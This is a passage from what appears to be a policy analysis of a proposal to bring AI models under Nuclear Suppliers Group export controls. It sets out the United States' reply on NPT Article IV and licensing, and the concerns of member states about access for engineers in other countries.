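In reply, the United States argues that Article IV does not give anyone an unconditional right to a particular transfer, and that a supplier may first judge whether the transfer fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. A licence requirement is also not a refusal, and the NSG reports that nearly all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded programmes. These points are reassuring for a utility that wants to buy access to Model C and can wait for a licence. They are less reassuring for a hospital physicist or a student who wants to ask a general model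 a question, since no developer would apply for a licence for one user and many would block the country.

The objection also has support inside the NSG. Brazil, South Africa and Argentina, which have each chaired the group since 2023, have stressed the need to balance export controls against access to technology or industrial development. Any of them could block a proposal. They might be more willing to accept a new entry if it came with a standing permission for help with operational safety at reactors under IAEA safeguards, similar to the quicker route in the American rules. That would address much of the practical concern, but not the complaint that 48 governments would be deciding what engineers in other countries may ask an AI model.
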